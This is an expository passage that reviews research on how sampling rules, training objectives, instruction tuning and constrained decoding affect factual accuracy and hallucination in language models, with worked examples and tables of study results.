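How much a sampling rule helps depends on how the model spreads probability across possible answers. If a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.99, an unrestricted draw is right about 98% of the time and greedy decoding 99%. If it gives 365 dates equal probabilities, both methods are right one time in 365. The rule matters most between these extremes, when the model gives the right answer the highest probability but also gives wrong answers substantial probability.

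The truncation rules also respond differently to a confident model. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p with the example of a sentence that describes a rainbow as the dispersion of "___". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, "sunlight" 1.3% and "water" 0.1%. A temperature of 3 flattens these to 34.4%, 8.1% and 3.4%. Top-p still allows "water", because the likelier tokens together now fall short of its cutoff. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets its threshold at 3.44%, which leaves only "light" and "sunlight". If the software applied min-p before the temperature, the threshold would be 9.83% and only "light" would remain.

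### Why cut the tail?

The main argument for truncation is that small risks add up over a long answer. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.1% chance of drawing a bad token from the unlikely end of the distribution, known as the tail. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one bad token in a 500-token answer is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The chance of at least one bad token is about 86% for a 2,000-token answer. Cutting the risk per step to 0.01% would lower the chance for a 500-token answer to about 5%. One bad token can also lead to further errors through the snowballing described earlier.

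Real tails hold more probability than 0.1%, though most of it is probably harmless. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, built a hallucination detector that reads the probabilities of a model's 20 likeliest tokens at each step. To check that 20 was enough, they measured how much probability these tokens held in 12 models:

| Tokens counted | Share of probability |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 57–65% |
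| Top 5 | 88–98% |
| Top 10 | 93–99% |
| Top 20 | 95–99.7% |

Unrestricted sampling would therefore pick a token outside the 20 most likely between 0.3% and 5% of the time. Even at 0.3%, about 78% of 500-token answers would contain at least one such token. Many of these tokens would be unusual but acceptable words, so the 78% figure is not a hallucination rate.

The same measurements are evidence against the idea that models hallucinate because they could write almost anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a top-k rule with k = 20 discards 99.96% of the vocabulary at every step and cuts the number of possible ten-token strings from about 10⁴⁷ to about 10¹³. Yet it removes only 0.3–5% of the probability at each step, because the model had already made nearly all of those strings very unlikely. Plausible falsehoods can easily remain among the top 20 tokens. When the answer is a month,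 for example, all twelve months fit within the top 20, so the rule can leave eleven wrong ones available.

### Tightening the cut as a sentence proceeds

An early experiment showed that the choice of rule can make a large difference to older models. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Each model had to continue prompts such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath". Their main measure was the share of named entities in the continuation, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

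For the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, this share was 33.3% with top-p at 0.9 and 20.9% with greedy decoding. Size also helped, since the smallest model's share with top-p was 63.7%. But the model with 8.3 billion parameters got 28.1% with greedy decoding, so in this experiment, switching that model from top-p to greedy decoding lowered the share more than making it 64 times larger.

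Greedy decoding had a serious cost, however. It often made the models repeat themselves, such as by giving the same American Cancer Society estimate over and over. Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does most damage late in a sentence. After "Samuel Witwer's father is", almost any grammatical beginning has been harmless so far, but the next few words decide whether the sentence is true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the top-p threshold as each sentence proceeds. For the t-th token in a sentence, the threshold is

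pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here p is the starting threshold, λ is the factor by which it shrinks at each token, and ω is its minimum. The threshold returns to p at each new sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.90 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth, and it reaches the minimum at the twelfth. In the five-city example, a threshold of 0.90 allows Vienna, Graz and Linz, while 0.30 allows only Vienna.

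They tested the method on the model with 1.3 billion parameters. Diversity in the table is based on how many different four-token sequences appear across ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Rule | Unsupported names | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

Factual-nucleus sampling got most of the accuracy of greedy decoding with much less repetition. It also made fewer errors than a lower fixed value of p at the same level of diversity. But it couldn't do much better than greedy decoding, which still left many errors. With greedy decoding, for example, the 530-billion-parameter model gave Gayle Forman as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. The author is Nicholas Sparks, and Forman writes similar books. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so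 randomness didn't cause this error.

The measure is also rough. It counts a true statement as an error if its names are missing from one Wikipedia article, and repetitive text has fewer chances to introduce new names. These models were not trained to follow requests, so the effect may differ in size in current chatbots.

### The dispute over min-p

Later work on truncation has mostly measured reasoning and writing quality. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. In one of their tests, the model Mistral 7B wrote out its reasoning as it solved school mathematics problems from a set called GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

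| Rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

At a temperature of 1, both truncation rules helped a good deal. This supports the argument for cutting off unlikely tokens, since one stray token can ruin a long calculation. Min-p's largest advantage was at temperatures of 1.5 and 2, which are unsuitable when the goal is correct answers. The best result in the table came from top-p at a temperature of 0.7.

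Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the evidence and concluded that min-p had no general advantage. The original analysis of human ratings left out a third of the scores, all for sampling without truncation. With those scores restored, they ran 12 statistical tests of whether min-p beat another rule at a given temperature. Five favored min-p at the usual 5% level, but only one did after correcting for the number of tests.

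Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the mathematics test on nine models, each before and after training in following requests. They tried 31 temperatures, and six settings for each truncation rule. A rule can look better just because more of its settings were tried, so they compared the best score from equal numbers of settings. Min-p was then largely indistinguishable from the others. At the request of min-p's inventors, they reran the test with a different prompt format, and min-p came out ahead for 2 of 12 models. They suggest that all the rules may perform about equally well after equal tuning, though they say this needs more research.

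This criticism of min-p is persuasive, but it doesn't show that truncation is useless, and neither side tested recall of facts. Both sides could also say more about how weak some of the benchmarks are. Nguyen and colleagues report that at a temperature of 3, min-p kept Mistral 7B's accuracy at 24.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25%.

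A smaller comparison has the same problem. *Top-b* (Halder and Dabre, 2026) tested seven sampling rules on GPQA with a 4-billion-parameter model, and accuracy was between 21% and 24% under all of them. The model did no better than guessing, so there was little for a sampling rule to improve. The paper's own rule, which adjusts its cutoff to the entropy at each step, produced the lowest average entropy but not the highest accuracy.

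### Why do long outputs become more random?

Small errors can also build up without any single serious one. A model is entropy calibrated when the entropy of its own text equals its average log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues tested this on base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a computer program and had it generate up to 1,024 more. The entropy per token rose as the output got longer. The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, so the rise was not a natural feature of long documents.

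This happens because a model in training always predicts the next token of something a person wrote, but when it generates text it has to continue its own output, including any odd token it has drawn. An odd token puts the model in a less familiar context, where it spreads its probability more widely, which makes further odd tokens more likely.

A 2020 theorem by Braverman and colleagues bounds the gap between a model's entropy and its log loss. If the model's KL divergence from the true distribution is ε, the gap at step t is at most ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.11 at the first token and about 3.2 at the thousandth. The entropy of a model that is very accurate for one token can therefore still drift far from its log loss over many tokens, though the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

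To predict whether larger models would drift less, Cao and colleagues studied a toy model that derails after it produces any token that appeared exactly once in its training data. The risk at each step is then the singleton rate for tokens, the same quantity that governs invented birthdays. They assumed that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. After m training tokens, the singleton rate is proportional to

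m^(1/α − 1)

Ten times as much data cuts the rate by about 54% if α = 1.5, but by only 19% if α = 1.1, because then a long list of rare words always provides new singletons. Cao and colleagues measured α at around 1 for the stories and Wikipedia passages and 1.5 for code, so they expected scale to help much more with code.

Their measurements of models with up to 72 billion parameters roughly agreed. For prose, the gap between entropy and log loss was proportional to model size raised to a power of about −0.05, so a tenfold increase in size reduces the gap by about 11%. For code, the power was about −0.3, so the same increase reduces it by about 50%. Newer model families improved somewhat faster than older ones, perhaps because of better training data. These results may explain why people use similar sampling settings for large and small models.

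Lowering the temperature can close the gap, but it makes the model worse at predicting human text. Suppose the probabilities for the five cities exactly match how often human writers use each one. The entropy and the log loss are then both 1.83 bits. A temperature of 0.5 reduces the entropy to 1.15 bits but raises the log loss to 2.11 bits, because the model now gives the less common cities too little probability. Top-p at 0.9 gives Salzburg and Berlin zero probability, which makes the log loss infinite because human writers sometimes choose them. Cao and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off when they lowered the temperature of real models to between 0.95 and 0.8. They didn't measure it for top-p or top-k.

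They also proved that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to high-entropy text later on, instead of just because it is improbable now. Its adjusted probabilities are proportional to

p(token)^(1+α) × exp(−α × expected future entropy)

In this formula, α sets the strength of the adjustment and is unrelated to the exponent for word frequencies. The proof assumes that someone can train accurate predictors of future entropy. The procedure would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so it is impractical.

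More random text isn't necessarily false, since a story can wander and still be good fiction. But this drift toward randomness is another reason to distrust the end of a long answer, particularly from a base model at a temperature of 1.

### When the likeliest answer is wrong

Sampling rules can't reduce errors when a model has no information about a person's birthday. If it gives n answers equal probabilities and one is right, the error rate is 1 − 1/n at every temperature, because raising equal numbers to the same power leaves them equal. For 365 dates, that is 99.7%. Truncation doesn't help either. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would keep 329 of the dates, chosen arbitrarily. The true date would have a 329/365 chance of being kept and then a 1/329 chance of being drawn, so its overall chance would still be 1/365.

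In a real model, the probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so greedy decoding gives whichever date is slightly more likely every time. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, the disagreement was at least a warning that it was guessing. Greedy decoding would have produced the same answer three times, removing that warning. *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a 2026 paper on industrial uses of language models, similarly notes that a lower temperature makes answers more repeatable but can't prevent hallucinations caused by missing, outdated or incorrect information in the model's parameters.

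A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence to a question it can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, under both greedy decoding and random sampling. They then put the same questions in different settings, such as a child asking for help with a school project, or a student called Bob taking a test that he only needs to pass. The models now got some of the questions wrong, even with greedy decoding.

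They measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain.

In the child setting, about 20% of the Mistral base model's wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9. The certainty of Gemma 2's wrong answers was about the same with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion, or slightly higher.

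Narrowing the sampling makes errors more frequent when the model's likeliest answer is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 and the right one has 0.1. An unrestricted draw is wrong 90% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 98.8%, and top-p at 0.9 raises it to 100%.

These confident errors don't seem to be random. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced them in the two settings. For Llama on one set of questions, using first-token probability, the overlap was 27%, versus under 4% for randomly chosen groups of errors. But the 10–40% figure is a share of errors on questions that a model could answer, under prompts meant to induce mistakes, so it doesn't measure what share of everyday hallucinations are confident.

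A model's uncertainty can still help identify its errors. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight sets of questions and found that the distribution of token entropies differed between hallucinated and faithful answers, in shape as well as average. A detector can use this difference to flag a doubtful answer, whereas a sampling rule always picks another token, even when the model is uncertain.

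### Does a low temperature make recent models more accurate?

Some experiments suggest that temperature has a large effect on accuracy. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested five models on questions from three datasets, asking each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and the smaller models in some cases lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

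Fastowski and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly at temperature zero, 1,000 for each model and dataset. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. At temperature zero it always gets this question wrong, while random sampling gets it right 40% of the time, but the experiment would have excluded the question. The results are good evidence that random sampling can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, especially at temperatures above 1, but they don't show how often it would do the reverse.

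Tests without this filter find much smaller effects. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a 2026 paper on little-known facts, compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions, using four recent open-weight models with 31 billion to 120 billion parameters and keeping every other setting the same. The share of questions answered completely correctly changed by at most 0.46 percentage points for any model, and no change was statistically significant. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, answered 16.0% of the questions completely correctly at a temperature of 1 and 15.8% at 0. This is the most relevant result for birthdays because it concerns obscure facts that a model has to recall from its training.

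The sampling rule may have made little difference because these models either put most of the probability on one answer or spread it thinly over many. Gains on some questions could also have canceled out losses on others.

Temperature also usually matters little when the answer is in a supplied text. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Most models' scores for similarity to the correct answer changed by no more than 0.02, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The main exception was Falcon-7B, an older and smaller model, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

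The largest of these studies comes from the company Kamiwaza AI. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. A program generated documents from a database of made-up facts, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each.

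Roig compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of these combinations, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of them. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

This conclusion goes too far, because it rests on comparing a temperature of zero with the best of three others. If temperature made no difference, zero would be best only about a quarter of the time. It had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of combinations, so it may still be the best single choice for someone who can't test several. The differences were usually small. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points.

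Roig has stronger evidence of a different problem with temperature zero, which is that some models given very long documents repeated themselves until they reached the maximum output length. For Llama 3.1 8B with 128,000 tokens of documents, this happened in 14.1% of responses at temperature zero and 2.1% at a temperature of 1. For GLM-4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.59% and 0.05%. Greedy decoding can't escape a loop once the repeated text becomes the most likely continuation, but a random draw can break it.

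The choice of model affected fabrication far more than the temperature did. Even at the settings that minimized fabrication, Llama 3.1 70B invented answers to 49.5% of the questions about things missing from the documents, compared with 1.2% for GLM-4.5. Both models were good at finding facts that were in the documents, scoring 90% and 98% respectively. Model size doesn't explain the differences in fabrication well, since Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less often (40.0%) than the 70B version. Roig attributes the differences mainly to how developers trained the models.

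## What happens when training narrows the distribution?

A sampling rule can only trim or rescale a model's existing probabilities. Further training can change which answer is most likely, so it can correct errors that no sampling rule can fix. Pretraining tends to spread probability widely, and later training concentrates it, sometimes drastically. Whether this reduces hallucination depends on which answers become more likely.

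### Why pretraining spreads probability

If the source gives a text x a probability of p(x) and the model gives it q(x), minimizing cross-entropy, as pretraining does, is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence:

forward KL = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum weights every possible text by how often the source produces it. Suppose 90% of the source's answers to a question are A and 10% are B, and both are true. A model that keeps these proportions but puts 10% of its output on falsehoods has a forward KL of 0.11 (in natural logarithms). A model that never states a falsehood but gives B a probability of one in a million has a forward KL of 1.06. Forward KL here penalizes almost omitting a truth ten times as much as including the same amount of falsehood.

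Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

reverse KL = Σ q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

Each text now counts in proportion to how often the model produces it. Omitting a truth adds little to the divergence, but producing any text that the source never produces makes it infinite. Chakrabarti's comparison of models with an oracle used this direction.

The two directions can favor very different models. Suppose two people called Ana Novak appear equally often in the training text, one born on 3 March and the other on 15 June. A very simple model answers "When was Ana Novak born?" by choosing the day and month independently, so it can also produce 3 June and 15 March. The table shows the best that such a model can do by each measure.

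| Date | Source | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 15 June | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 June | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 15 March | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model with the lowest forward KL covers both true dates but is wrong half the time. The one with the lowest reverse KL always gives the first date, so it is never wrong but misses the second, a small case of mode collapse. (Always answering 15 June would give an equally low reverse KL.) Each model's divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, in the direction it minimizes and infinite in the other. The direction matters only when a model can't fit the source. A model that could make the month depend on the day, as any real language model can, would match the source exactly, and both divergences would be zero.

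Pretraining uses forward KL because minimizing it requires only documents. Calculating reverse KL would require knowing how likely the source was to produce each text the model writes. Later training on ratings of the model's own answers works more like reverse KL, since raters can penalize a falsehood the model writes but can't reward a truth it leaves out.

### Skipping the most surprising examples

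Forward KL also makes a model reproduce flaws in its training data. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, studied this in models that write headlines for news articles. They checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would see. One gave Thursday as the day a Microsoft product would be available, though the text didn't include a day. To predict such headlines, a model has to learn to make up details like the day.

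The headlines with outside facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Kang and Hashimoto therefore proposed loss truncation, which skips the examples that are hardest for a model to predict. The developer first trains on all the data, because early losses are a poor guide to quality. The program then records the last 10,000 losses and skips any new example whose loss is in the top share c. For headlines they set c at 0.6, so they skipped far more than the 35% of examples that needed outside facts.

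The aim was to approximate training on total variation, the distance measure Wu and colleagues used, because it is hard to minimize directly. A single example can add only a limited amount to total variation, whereas its log loss has no upper limit, so a few bad examples do much less damage when a model is trained on total variation than on log loss.

Human raters scored how much of each headline the article supported. Headlines sampled from a normally trained model scored 2.96, and those from beam search, which looks for a highly probable whole sequence, scored 3.51. Loss truncation scored 3.79, higher than the 3.63 for the original headlines, many of which included outside facts. However, this result also relied on a narrow sampling rule that generated a batch of headlines and picked one from the most likely tenth. With that rule, a measure of diversity fell to 0.12, compared with 0.88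 for loss truncation alone and 0.98 for the normal model. The raters didn't score loss truncation alone for factual support, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from training.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the method on five datasets of summaries and simplified texts. They counted an output as a hallucination if it contained a specific detail, such as a name, number or date, that wasn't in the source text. They also tested their own version, which decides what to skip using only the loss on such details. The table shows the share of outputs with a hallucination.

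| Dataset | Normal training | Loss truncation | Loss on details only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical summaries) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi (simplified medical text) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

The original method helped on every dataset but often left many errors. Flores and Cohan found that flawed examples had only slightly higher losses than sound ones, so no cutoff could separate them. The loss on details was usually a better signal, but in XSum, unsupported details had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35). On CNN/DailyMail, deleting every training sentence that contained an unsupported detail worked much better than either version, reducing the rate to 32.0%. The newer version's result on ASSET needs some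 caution because two of its quality scores are identical to those for MedEasi, which looks like a copying error.

A high loss means only that a model assigns a text low probability. If the model has never read about a person, it assigns the same low probability to the person's true birthday as to each of the 364 false dates, so loss truncation would discard true and false birthdays alike.

### How much does instruction tuning narrow the output?

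In current chatbots, instruction tuning does much of the narrowing. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens that a model chooses among at each step. For outputs of N tokens with a total entropy of H, again in natural logarithms,

branching factor = exp(H / N)

A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. The five possible birthplaces in the earlier example, with probabilities from 0.50 for Vienna down to 0.03 for Berlin, amount to about 3.6 equally likely choices.

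Yang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, sampling with top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1. Tuning cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its base value overall. At the start of an answer, the reduction was sometimes tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. If those figures held for ten tokens, the effective number of openings would fall from about 62 billion to about six. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

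This may be why temperature made so little difference when researchers tested recent models on obscure facts. On a set of science and mathematics questions, switching from fairly cautious to unrestricted sampling lowered the base Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Tuning doesn't always protect accuracy this well, though. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 50.5%.

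The branching factor usually fell as an answer got longer, even in base models. Cao and colleagues, however, found that entropy per token rose as base models generated more text. A likely explanation is that top-p sampling at 0.9 removes most of the odd tokens that send a model off course. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued.

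The tuning stage that reduces the branching factor most differs between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, learning to imitate example answers reduced the branching factor by 42%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced it by a further 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 15% and 26%.

Tuning may mostly steer a model onto narrow paths it already has. To test this, Yang and colleagues had the base Llama-3-70B write most of each answer, but a much smaller tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these supplied words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. A few typical chatbot words, such as "Sure", could therefore account for some of the narrowing without any change in what the model has learned about the world.

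Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, object that an average per token ignores the length of answers. A branching factor of 2 over 10 tokens gives about 1,000 effective answers, while a factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens gives about 83 million. They measured the total entropy of an answer, including its length, and found that tuning generally reduced this too, by amounts that depended heavily on the task. But the randomness remaining in tuned models was much more closely related to differences in meaning. So some of what tuning removes is probably variety in wording, which has little effect on truth.

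Concentrating probability can also worsen calibration, as happened with GPT-4 after reinforcement learning. Suppose a calibrated model gives Vienna a probability of 0.50, and further training raises this to 0.90 and lowers the probabilities of the other four cities in proportion. Across many such questions, a random draw is now right about 47% of the time, up from 34%, so the model hallucinates less. But its top answer, which now has a probability of 0.90, is still right only half the time.

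### Wrong answers when the right one was likely

If tuning makes models more decisive, they may choose a wrong answer even when they give the right one a substantial probability. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions with greedy decoding. For each question, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2.

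Between 16% and 47% of hallucinations were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size in both model families. The trend was the same at any threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the model got a question wrong when the right answer's total was at least 0.2.

| Model | Correct | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | Wrong despite at least 0.2 |
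|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 2,117 | 667 | 32% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 38% |

Larger models made fewer errors in total. Commitment failures became more common with size, but other errors fell by more, from 2,298 to 1,131 between the smallest and largest Qwen models. Commitment failures rose only because larger models give the right answer a substantial probability on many more questions. When they do, they are less likely than the smallest models to get the question wrong. Yeom and colleagues' conclusion that larger models "misfire more often on what they know" is therefore true only of the number of failures.

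A model can fail by splitting probability between several names for the right answer. In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, a total of 0.490. But the most likely single token was "Mos", the start of a different answer, at 0.312, so greedy decoding chose it. A random draw would have favored the cathedral. A temperature of 0.5 would have favored "Mos" instead, because it squares the probabilities, which reduces the share of an answer split between several names. Counting only these four tokens, the cathedral's share would fall from 61% to 48%.

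Splitting probability among different names for the right answer is mainly a problem for small models and base models. When the tuned Qwen2.5-72B chose a wrong first token, one name typically held over 99% of the right answer's total probability, but the wrong token was about 1.65 times as likely as that total. Yeom and colleagues tried a decoding rule that adds up the probabilities of the different names before choosing, but it corrected only 1.8% of these first-token errors in the tuned model and 6.7% in the base version.

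Tuning also made the models more confident in their wrong choices. In the first-token errors, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models. It stayed near 0.30 in the base models, so size alone doesn't seem to produce the extra confidence. But commitment failures were also common in the largest base models, at 42% of errors for Qwen and 40% for Llama, so tuning can't be the main reason their share of errors rises.

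The 16–47% range probably overstates how often a model had the right answer available. In about four-fifths of commitment failures, the first token matched the right answer but a later one didn't. For example, a model might write "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that a high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model was close to naming the economist. Commitment failures in which the first token was already wrong made up only 3–10% of hallucinations. Even this range is approximate, since a token such as "C" can begin many different answers.

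Another concern is that the scoring program looked for an accepted name in each answer, so it counted a correct answer with an unlisted spelling as a hallucination. The tuned Qwen3.5-9B was marked wrong on 31% of questions even when at least 80% of its probability was on accepted first tokens. Some of those answers may have been correct but in a different form.

The size comparison also mixes model generations, since Qwen2.5-72B is older than the smaller Qwen3.5 models. The main text describes the small Qwen models as compressed to 4-bit precision, which could alter their probabilities, but an appendix lists them as 16-bit. The small Qwen base models often began with a blank line instead of an answer, so their first tokens are poor evidence of what they would have answered. The best evidence that tuning increases confidence comes from the Llama models and the largest Qwen model.

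### Repeating some facts on purpose

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination falls as miscalibration rises, so a model could hallucinate less if it were overconfident about the right things. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to do this by repeating some training facts.

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, trained on facts about films. With no extra weight on any training examples, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving every example the same extra weight had no effect because it left their relative frequencies unchanged.

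They then trained small neural networks on made-up biographies, each with seven details such as a birth date, home town and employer. In the main experiment, T5-Small learned from the biographies as usual for two-thirds of training. After that, a random 5% of the examples appeared ten times each. With a singleton rate of about 28%, hallucination fell by roughly 40%.

Accuracy on direct questions, such as when a named person was born, stayed about the same after the change. Normal training would have kept improving it slowly, so the model missed some learning. The method also takes more computing, about 1.5 times as much for one of the settings Miao and Kearns recommend. They warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

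The result also depends on the type of network. T5 has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, whereas GPT-2, like most current chatbots, uses a single network for both. In two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages made little difference. So the 40% figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a chatbot.

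In the town of 1,000 people, repetition can reduce the hallucination rate. The calibrated model put 20% of its probability on birthdays it had never read. Suppose further training multiplies the probability of 40 known birthdays by ten, and the model rescales all its probabilities to sum to 1. Those 40 birthdays go from 4% of its output to 29%, and the hallucination rate falls from 19.9% to 14.7%. The model makes fewer errors because it writes about the same 40 people more often. If someone asks about one of the 200 missing residents, it still has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models wrote without being asked a question, so the reduction they found may have the same limitation.

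In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) repeated the bigram experiment with different facts and found only a "modest, nonmonotonic decrease" in hallucination. They were more interested in the opposite case, where training flattens the distribution. Differentially private training adds random noise to limit any single example's influence on the model. In the bigram models, more noise led to more hallucination.

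They saw the same pattern in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, after further training on Wikipedia articles that were not in its earlier training data. With normal training, 37.7% of its claims about recent AI topics were supported. This fell to 33.8% with a weak privacy guarantee and 31.6% with a stronger one.

Noise may be a cause alongside flattening, because it also prevents a model from learning facts. Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. With no noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. Under the two strictest privacy settings, it learned no facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

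The ranking of tokens by probability also seems to matter. On articles that GPT-J had seen in pretraining, private training preserved this ranking, and hallucination hardly changed. On new articles, the ranking changed and hallucination rose. All these tests used a low temperature of 0.3, which favors the top token, so flattening the distribution without changing the ranking would do less harm than at a temperature of 1.

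### When does narrowing by training help?

Further training helps most when it makes a right answer more likely than a wrong one that had ranked above it, which sampling rules can't do. It also helps when the right answer is already the most likely and training shifts probability to it from the other answers. But if the most likely answer is wrong, shifting probability to it makes the error more frequent and harder to notice.

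Sharpening the distribution does not make a model more accurate about a birthday it has never read. Suppose tuning moves the model from equal probabilities for all 365 dates to a probability of 0.9 for one arbitrary date. On average, it is still wrong 99.7% of the time. But someone who asks three times now has a 73% chance of getting the same date each time, up from less than 1 in 100,000, so asking again is much less likely to expose a guess. To reduce such errors, training has to supply the missing dates or move probability from the dates to "I don't know".

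## Do grammars and schemas make answers more truthful?

Developers can also limit a model's output with rules that every answer must follow. Software often depends on such rules because a program that books meetings, for example, can't act on free prose. Many programs exchange data as JSON, a format that pairs names with values, as in {"birth_year": 1974}. A schema specifies which names an answer must contain and what kind of value goes with each. A grammar sets similar rules for more complicated text, such as equations or computer code.

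Constrained decoding enforces a grammar or schema as the model generates text, by setting the probability of every token that would violate it to zero. Unlike top-p or min-p, it uses information from outside the model. That information usually concerns only the form of the output, so a false birth year can satisfy the schema just as well as the true one.

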